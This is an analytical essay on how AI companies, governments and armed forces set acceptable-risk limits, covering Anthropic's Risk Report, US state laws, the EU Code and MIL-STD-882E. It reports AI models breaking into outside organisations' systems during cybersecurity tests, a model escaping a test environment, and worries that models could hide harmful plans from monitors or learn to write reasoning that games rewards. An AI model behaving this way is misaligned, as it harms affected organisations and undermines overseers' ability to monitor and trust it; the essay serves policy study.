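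Unlike Google's misuse rule, OpenAI's Critical rule also applies during development. The Hugging Face incident showed that a model can already do damage at that stage. Google separately assesses the danger of a model acting on its own, as a possible loss of control, so a model can reach Google's critical cyber level without triggering any requirement to slow development.

### Anthropic's August Risk Report

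Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its closest equivalent to the decisions about Astra and Argon was its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering events up to 15 July. The company assessed three dangers: AI systems acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It also revealed a staff-only model it calls Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than its best public model at the time.

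Anthropic raised its rating of the first danger from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company has no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". He would be inclined to call the risk medium.

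The rating depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models probably cannot hide harmful plans from the people and systems that monitor them. If that is true, the lack of evidence of serious misbehaviour is reassuring. But some of the evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, and Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally let that reasoning influence rewards during training. This affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for its Mythos Preview model and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model rewarded partly for its written reasoning may learn to write whatever scores well. Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview harder to monitor.

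Anthropic's estimate for new kinds of biological weapons gives a better idea of what "low" can mean. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a successful weapon is used at 5% to 20% per decade. For ten such groups, these figures give a chance of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Anthropic cites.

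Anthropic also notes that a 1% yearly chance of a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a new weapon could be at least ten times as destructive as the pandemic. If the 1% chance means $200 billion in expected damage a year, then a 1 in 50 chance per decade (about 0.2% a year) of something ten times worse means $400 billion a year. The bottom of the range gives $1 billion a year. Anthropic's models would be responsible for only part of either amount, but a single word that covers both sets only a loose limit on risk. Mowshowitz considers even the top of the range too low, partly because it gives little weight to accidental release.

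Anthropic concluded that Model 2 had not reached the company's threshold for automated research. One of its tests measures how often a model finds the underlying cause of technical problems that its staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. But the company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported.

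The conclusion mattered because Anthropic's conditional promise to delay development applies only to models that have crossed the research threshold or are about to. The company had revised that threshold and the one for new weapons in July. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change their limits if a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below a limit. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have so far made good decisions about what to release, but he would prefer that they keep to a limit even when it seems unnecessary, since that is the point of committing in advance.

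Anthropic told Axios that it often builds exploratory models it never intends to sell, so its decision not to release Model 2 was not necessarily a sign of restraint. After a short review, mainly discussions among senior staff, the company began a limited internal trial of the model in better-controlled settings. By August, its staff were using the model heavily for coding and generating data. Any danger from using Model 2 to build later models therefore remained, even though no customer had access to it.

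### Why Anthropic thought the risk was worth taking

In the Risk Report, Anthropic defended going ahead by citing its restricted release of Mythos Preview, its alignment research, its support for some safety laws, its refusal of certain military uses and its openness about its own mistakes. It concluded that continued development passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz accepts that several of these benefits are real but doubts that Anthropic can judge them objectively.

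Most items on the list are benefits only if a less careful company would otherwise lead the industry. If nobody built such models, nobody would need Anthropic to restrict access to one. The argument therefore depends on what other companies would do without Anthropic, which is much harder to establish than what Anthropic has done. The company also considered it right to continue both when the risk was "very low" and when the rating rose to "low", so a higher rating did not automatically change its decision.

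In August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

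The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Delaying one training run can set a company back by much less than the length of the delay, because smaller-scale research continues and staff can use the time to prepare a better run. By comparison, the common limit in Gan's race model lengthened the most dangerous period of development by more than four years.

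The delay could still be useful even if the resulting model arrives almost as soon. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft, and better alignment could prevent an accident. But the AI Futures Project's estimate is evidence against treating the delay as a substitute for slowing the industry.

### How much outsiders can check

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. GovAI says Anthropic's Risk Reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report when the company published it.

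METR examined part of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in an argument, but they cannot tell whether the company left out inconvenient evidence. Anthropic has since announced that it will give independent evaluators more access.

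Outside reviewers can make a difference even with limited access. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Later evidence about the model's weaknesses made that conclusion easier to accept.

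More basically, companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found these cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought the models might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some relevant records, which showed a fourth break-in, in January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

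Anthropic also learned that its filters against biological weapons had not covered work by outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had exchanged 133 million messages with its models without those filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the August report. Anthropic raised its February assessment of the weapons risk from "very low" to "low". The February rating honestly reflected what the company believed, but some of the protection it relied on was missing.

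The report made Mowshowitz slightly more confident in Anthropic because a company that wanted only to look good would be unlikely to publish such failures. But a company can be open about some problems while being guarded about others. In September, the office of US congressman Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had withheld records of its security incidents and had not fully answered most of his questions. Outsiders also cannot compare the dangers that companies disclosed with those they found and kept secret.

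### What executives' estimates reveal about their tolerance

None of the three companies has said how much risk of catastrophe it would accept, but some AI executives have estimated the risk. Since they have continued developing AI, their estimates might seem to show how much risk they accept. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, declined to give a number in a podcast interview in July 2025 but said the risk was not zero.

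These figures are far above what older industries accept. Amodei's 25%, spread evenly over 20 years, is about 1.4% a year, more than 140 times the level at which the British nuclear industry considers a risk of death unacceptable. But the executives were describing different outcomes, did not explain how they calculated their figures, and were talking about AI in general.

Their decisions therefore do not show that they would accept a 25% chance of disaster from their own companies' work, because the relevant figure is the difference that one company makes. An executive might believe that the world faces a 25% chance of catastrophe if her company continues and 24% if it stops. By continuing, she accepts one extra percentage point. If she instead thinks that, if her company stopped, a less careful rival would take its place and raise the risk to 27%, continuing lowers the risk by two points,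 and she could choose it without being willing to accept any added risk.

Even one percentage point is a large increase in risk if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $10 million puts the loss at $80,000 trillion. The $200 billion that society gained in the earlier example would then justify raising the probability by only 1 in 400,000. Justifying an increase of one percentage point would take benefits worth $800 trillion, or about seven years of world economic output. An executive who accepts that increase must expect benefits on that scale, perhaps from curing diseases, or give the deaths less weight than this calculation does.

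Companies usually reply that abstaining would not lower the total risk, because others would build the same systems anyway. Anthropic made this argument when it gave up its promise to pause. But in its August report, it acknowledged that it speeds up its competitors in several ways. Some train their models on Claude's answers, and some use Claude to develop their own AI. Anthropic's research spreads, and its success attracts investment to the industry. If Anthropic's progress helps its rivals advance, stopping would slow them down and somewhat lower the risk from their systems. Anthropic could still be right that losing its influence and its safety research would do more harm.

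Each company can be right that stopping alone would barely reduce the risk, and the world can still be in great danger. Suppose there are five developers and a 25% chance of catastrophe. If any one of them stopped, the risk would fall to 24%, but if all five stopped, it would fall to 2%. Each company accepts one percentage point of risk by continuing, but together they accept 23, even if no executive would be willing to take a 23-point risk. OpenAI says that it will press for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. A sincere company in this position would want such an agreement, but pressing for one requires little of the company while none exists.

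A company's conduct reveals more about the risk it will accept when rivals would not cause the same harm in its place. If OpenAI's own model breaks out of a test environment, OpenAI cannot excuse the damage by pointing to other developers. After the Hugging Face incident, it gave up two weeks of important training and accepted much higher computing costs to prevent a repetition. This shows that it was willing to accept at least those losses, but not how much more it would have accepted or how much risk remained.

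Anthropic's November delay is harder to reconcile with the claim that one company's restraint achieves nothing. If its rivals carried on, a six-week wait would be worthwhile only for the safety work done in that time. Amodei may also have hoped that other companies would follow, which would mean he believed one developer's actions can affect how much risk the others take.

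## How governments set limits for AI developers and for themselves

In nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, public regulators usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they stay within that limit. Behrens and Özcan compared these industries with AI in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* and found that AI developers mostly governed themselves. Newer AI laws in Europe and the United States make developers publish and report more, but still largely let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

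### Where the older numbers came from

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive sorts industrial risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

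These limits partly reflect what people already put up with. HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because miners, quarry workers, demolition crews and deep-sea fishermen faced roughly that risk, according to the consultancy Risktec. It set the limit for the public ten times lower because other people impose the risk on them. HSE also set a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 50 or more people at any one major industrial site. That figure came from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. Guidance hosted by the British nuclear regulator, ONR, warns that the limits for nuclear power may not suit every other industry.

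The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also started from everyday dangers. Under its 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, and reactor operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal limits the added risk to about 5 in 10 million a year. The regulator also uses a simpler benchmark, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core. With about 90 reactors, that would allow roughly one damaged core every 110 years. Behrens and Özcan report that France uses a limit ten times stricter.

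The aviation standard of 1 in a billion per flight-hour was derived more roughly. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces it to the British officials who certified Concorde. In the 1960s, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours and guessed that faulty aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed that at most 100 kinds of system failure could destroy an aircraft, and allowed each kind a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight-hours.

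Regulators don't rely on these numbers alone. Behrens and Özcan describe the US reactor figures as requirements, but the NRC's policy is that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits. An aircraft design can meet the 1 in a billion figure and still fail certification, for example because a single fault could cause a catastrophe. HSE's upper limits rarely affect decisions, because the risks in most industries are well below them. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 13,000 British workers in farming, forestry and related trades died at work, compared with a limit of 1 in 1,000.

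### Why AI does not fit the method

Concorde's certifiers could start from an accident rate because airliners had been flying for decades. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and testing cannot produce one. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, an engineer would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating how often independent parts would fail together.

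AI safeguards may fail on the same requests. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses 1 in 100. If their failures are unrelated, 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests gets past both. If the same disguised wording fools both, as many as 1 in 100 could get through, and attackers will look for that wording. Developers also release new models every few months, so a good record with one model is weak evidence about the next.

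Several groups are adapting older risk assessment methods to AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose applying tools such as fault trees to each path from a hazard to a harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticises current practice for relying on selective tests and undocumented assumptions. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI. Better methods can expose weak assumptions, but many of the inputs will remain expert judgements for now. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected such judgements from more than 270 specialists.

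Borrowing a limit from another industry is risky too, because existing limits differ greatly when applied to very large disasters. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses for individuals would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of it each year. HSE's limit for large accidents would be far stricter. One common way to extend it is to require that accidents killing ten times as many people be ten times less likely. The yearly limit would then be 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 1,000 people, and 1 in 800 billion for one that kills all 8 billion. HSE designed its large-accident limit for industrial sites and doubts that it suits even dam failures.

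Aviation regulation is a better model for risks that nobody can quantify. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability rule because evacuations vary too much, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For new kinds of systems with no track record, it expects extra safety margins, which the manufacturer may be able to relax as evidence accumulates. For software too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts evidence of a rigorous development process. An AI regulator could use all three methods without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

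### Laws that let developers choose their limits

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025), but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may use other methods. Those that sign the Code's safety chapter must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

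Measure 4.1 of the Code covers risk acceptance. For each of the four dangers, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that approach is sound. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests may underestimate a model and users may get around safeguards. The developer itself then determines whether the risk is acceptable and whether to proceed (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

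The Code does not set a maximum level of risk. If one developer tolerated a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack and another tolerated only 1 in 100,000, both might comply. Neither would have to state its figure, because the tiers can be based on capabilities alone.

The European Commission can still reject a developer's reasoning. The AI Act lets it demand information, test models, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In practice, the Commission may therefore set Europe's limit case by case, by rejecting particular justifications. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code could also influence what people expect of developers elsewhere.

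California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as an incident that injures at least 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, according to a summary by MultiState (2025). HSE's limit for large accidents uses almost the same number of victims but counts only deaths. It also sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 sets no maximum frequency, so developers have to plan for such incidents without being told how unlikely they should be.

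Under California's SB 53, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also disclose whether it reached any of their risk thresholds, according to a California Legislature analysis. The text of the law also requires them to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

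The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the developer's own framework, according to another California Legislature analysis. Legislators had earlier considered a $10 million maximum and public disclosure of the internal assessments, but they weakened both provisions, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. In Europe, the same company could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

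Fining developers for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones. If a company promises that its model will raise novices' success rate at a dangerous task by no more than 10 percentage points, and the measured increase is 12, it has clearly broken its promise. A company that promised only to reduce the risk "sufficiently" could release the same model and argue that it had complied. But the law makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon a clear promise, which matters because companies previously enforced their own frameworks.

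New York came closer to setting its own limit. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would have had to decide what was unreasonable, but developers could not have relied on their own definition alone. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

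The final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Auditors may uncover missing tests or broken promises, but without an official level of acceptable risk, they will find it harder to object when a company faithfully follows a framework that permits too much danger.

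### Federal intervention in 2026

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) described a broad move away from caution in August 2025. Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, and the White House had warned in its AI plan against smothering the technology in bureaucracy. Less than a year later, the same administration was intervening in the release of individual models.

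A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require developers to get a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict foreign access to technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

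The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

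The administration has not published a criterion for when a model is too dangerous to release, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the testing framework. Its actions show only a little about how much risk it tolerates. Suppose, using invented figures, that the 19-day withdrawal cost Anthropic and its customers $2 billion, and that officials acted only to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe. They must then have thought the withdrawal reduced the catastrophe's probability by at least 1 in 5,000. But they may have been more worried about foreign access to the models, in which case the calculation does not apply.

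The decision to let the models return is also hard to interpret. Officials may have kept the same tolerance for risk and decided that better safeguards had reduced the danger, or they may have become willing to accept the original risk.

Secrecy has some advantages, because publishing the exact results that worry officials could show attackers where a model is most useful, and a fixed rule might miss a new danger. However, a company that does not know the standard cannot prepare for it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats competing developers equally. It is also hard to call a request voluntary when the government has shown it can take a company's products off the market.

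### China's numerical tests

China's regulators have set numerical limits, but mainly for what chatbots write. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets the pass marks. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

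Anyone with the questions and an agreed way of marking the answers can check whether a model meets these limits. The last limit also protects users from a model that refuses everything. But the main categories of unacceptable content include political subversion, discrimination and commercial wrongdoing, so a high score is little evidence of whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The same document advises developers to pay attention to models that deceive people, copy themselves, or can be misused to make malware or biological or chemical weapons, though it sets no pass mark for any of these risks.

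The standards committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) covers loss of control and weapons more fully. It recommends grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed. It is guidance and does not state an acceptable probability of catastrophe. China has more control than the United States over which chatbots reach the public, but its published texts do not show that it tolerates less catastrophic risk.

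### Rules for the government's own systems

US civilian agencies follow separate rules for their own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, set out these rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Examples include systems that help control a power grid or decide who receives a benefit.

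Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using these systems.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after assessing the risk in writing. The officer can do this only if following the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, review it every year and publish a summary. Small pilot projects can also be exempt.

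As at AI companies, the organisation that wants to use the system decides whether to make an exception, and OMB does not say how serious an impediment has to be to justify one. Unlike a company's exception, every waiver leaves a public record, with a reason that legislators and journalists can challenge.

These rules depend on how an agency uses a model, not on how powerful the model is. An agency could use the most capable model to draft routine letters without triggering them, while a simple program that helps decide disability claims would have to meet them all. This approach makes sense for protecting the people agencies deal with, but it doesn't address dangers that arise while a company is training a model. The rules also exclude national security systems.

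### What risk the public would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports one of the few surveys to ask about specific probabilities. Half of the 933 Australians surveyed would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay for the same reduction.

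When asked about standards more generally, 94% of respondents wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel calculates that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than aviation, but he is comparing deaths that airlines have caused with forecasts of a disaster that has not happened. The answers about delay and catastrophe are more useful because they do not depend on this comparison.

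People may still be more cautious in a survey than in practice, because they give up nothing by saying yes to a ten-year delay. In a poll of 3,008 American voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A government that accepted more risk than its voters wanted might therefore lose few votes over it, at least until something went wrong.

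### Whether governments should set a number

The best reason for a government to set a numerical limit is that it can cap the total risk from all developers. No single company can do this, and company frameworks have no mechanism for dividing a total among developers. Concorde's certifiers started with an allowance for the whole aircraft and divided it among the possible failures. A government could do something similar for AI. If it tolerated a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that killed at least 1,000 people, it could allow each of five developers 1 in 5,000. A sixth developer could then enter only if the other five reduced their shares.

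Dividing up the risk would be harder than it was for Concorde. If an attacker could use any of five similar models, removing one might barely reduce the danger, and there would be no obvious way to divide the blame among their developers. But a common limit would at least keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones, and publishing the limit would force the government to defend its choice to voters.

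The main objection is that nobody can measure the risk well enough to enforce the limit. The top of Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths from AI-assisted epidemics was about 250 times the bottom. With that much uncertainty, a developer could often choose assumptions that put its model's estimated risk below the limit, and an official who wanted to block the model could choose assumptions that put it above. A company might also do less to reduce risk once its estimate fell below the limit, even if further precautions were cheap.

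Even so, a rough estimate can be enough to show that a risk is too high. The forecasters Noetel cites put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Spread evenly over 75 years, even 2% is about 1 in 3,750 a year. That exceeds HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for an accident that kills 50 people at one site, and these forecasts concern far worse events. A government that adopted anything like the British limit would therefore conclude that the risk was too high, unless it thought the forecasters were badly wrong.

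Experience in the older industries suggests using a numerical risk limit as a starting point and not as the whole test. HSE and the FAA both combine numbers with required precautions, and neither accepts a favourable estimate as sufficient on its own. An AI regulator could follow the advice that Koessler and colleagues give companies and use a risk limit to decide which capabilities need strong safeguards. It could then require those safeguards even when a developer's calculation suggests they are unnecessary. The regulator would still need enough expertise to question a developer's evidence and enough authority to stop a release.

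Committing to a figure would also limit the government's own freedom. HSE acknowledges that the tolerable level of risk may differ between peace and war, and a government that sees AI as a contest with a rival state may not want to commit to a peacetime figure. Without one, the White House can be strict with one model and lenient with the next, and nobody outside can show that it has exceeded its own limit.

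## How armed forces decide which dangers to accept

Armed forces can't avoid dangerous equipment, so they were deciding how much danger to accept from it long before AI companies existed. The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has a written procedure for this. Engineers rate each hazard, and the rating determines how senior an official must be to accept it. The procedure works best for hardware that behaves in battle as it did in tests, which AI often doesn't. In January 2026 the defence secretary told the department to judge the risks of AI as if the country were at war.

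### How the Pentagon rates a hazard

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the procedure. The current version, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the same standard with one set of amendments. For each hazard, engineers first choose a severity category according to the worst credible accident:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million.
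- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs someone a day's work, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything less.

They then estimate how likely the accident is over the life of one item, such as a single vehicle or missile. The standard defines the probability levels in words and suggests figures for them in an appendix. Severity and probability together give the risk level:

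| Chance over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

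The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) specifies who can accept each level of risk. A programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. A Serious risk needs the signature of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, or someone of equal rank. Only the top acquisition official of a service such as the army, or of the whole department, can accept a High risk. Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, a representative of the equipment's future users, equal in rank to the official who signs, must agree.

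That last rule gives some of the people exposed to the danger a say in the decision, though not civilians who live near a battlefield. AI companies' safety frameworks have no equivalent. The military procedure forbids very little. A senior enough official can accept a High risk, and the standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the right authority is willing to accept.

The matrix's top severity category starts at a single death, so an accident that would kill one mechanic gets the same rating as an equally likely accident that would kill 10,000 people. This simplification is reasonable for a truck or a helicopter, but it makes the matrix a poor tool for assessing the disasters that AI developers' frameworks are meant to prevent.

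### Where the probability estimate fails

Suppose an army wants to buy a gun that uses AI to recognise enemy drones and shoot them down. The worst hazard is that it mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone and shoots it down. People would die, so the severity is Catastrophic.

Each gun will encounter about 1,000 friendly aircraft during its service life. The engineers run three million simulated encounters, and the gun never fires at a friendly aircraft. They can then be 95% confident that the gun fires at friendly aircraft less than once in a million encounters, which puts the chance of it doing so during its service life below 1 in 1,000. The hazard is Remote and the risk is Serious, so a programme executive officer can accept it.

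But suppose that one friendly aircraft in 100 appears in conditions the simulation left out, such as heavy smoke or a new kind of jamming, and the gun fires at one in 50 of those. The real error rate is then 2 in 10,000 encounters. Over 1,000 encounters, the chance of at least one shootdown is 18%, so the hazard is Frequent, the risk is High and the wrong official has accepted it. More simulations of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake.

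An enemy will also look for the conditions in which the gun misidentifies aircraft and try to create them everywhere at once. If 100 guns each encounter five friendly aircraft on the first day of jamming, the army can expect to shoot down ten of them unless somebody switches the guns off. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, makes this point in a CNAS paper on autonomous weapons and operational risk. Unlike a single soldier's misjudgment, a software flaw can repeat in every copy until people notice and intervene.

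The standard states that software's probability of failure "cannot be based on historical data", so it replaces the probability estimate with a measure of how much control the software has. Software that can cause an accident before anyone has time to step in gets the highest rating. If the accident could also be catastrophic, as with the gun, the engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If they skip any of this, they must record the risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask a senior official to accept the risk.

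This approach suits conventional software, in which the code determines what the program does. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of values set during training, and its code mostly describes how to multiply numbers. Engineers could therefore inspect every line of the gun's code without learning how it will react to a helicopter in smoke.

The measure of control can also understate software's influence. Software gets a much lower rating if it only gives an operator information and doesn't need the operator to act to prevent an accident. The standard then doesn't require any analysis of design or code, even when the possible harm is catastrophic. A program that recommends targets to a human could get this lower rating. But if the operators are tired or rushed and approve nearly everything, the program largely determines who gets hit.

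The Pentagon has known about these gaps for years. The air force drafted a replacement, 882F, in January 2021. Its cover letter called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking", according to a talk at a defence industry conference (Green, 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*). In October 2024 the officials in charge of the revision reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and had not yet decided whether to revise it (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). Air force safety instructions still referred to 882E in May 2026 (U.S. Air Force, 2026).

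Under the 2023 amendments, safety engineers should also consider harm to civilians, according to Hales (2023) in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The aim was to encourage features such as a way to abort a missile's attack after launch.

### One in a billion

The strictest safety limits in the US military apply to nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* gives two limits on the probability that a weapon detonates before it receives the signals that enable and arm it. The limit is one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions such as a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike.

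The United States has roughly 3,700 nuclear warheads. If each one just meets the first limit, the chance that any of them ever detonates by accident in normal conditions is about 1 in 270,000. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents from 1950 to 1980. If each had involved one weapon that just met the second limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 31,000.

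Nobody could confirm such figures by counting accidents, so engineers rely on a few simple physical barriers. One type of switch blocks electricity from the detonators unless it receives a signal that a fire or short circuit is unlikely to produce. Other components fail in a fire before the heat can damage the switches, and leave the weapon unable to detonate. In *One in a Million Given the Accident*, Weaver describes how the weapons laboratories support this design with tests and computer models. He also notes that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, despite many accidents and close calls.

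The drone-killing gun could have a similar barrier. A metal stop that kept it from pointing at the approach to a friendly airfield would protect aircraft there, even if the AI mistook them for drones. But the gun also couldn't shoot down drones coming from that direction. It is much harder to identify an equivalent barrier for an AI system that plans campaigns or writes software.

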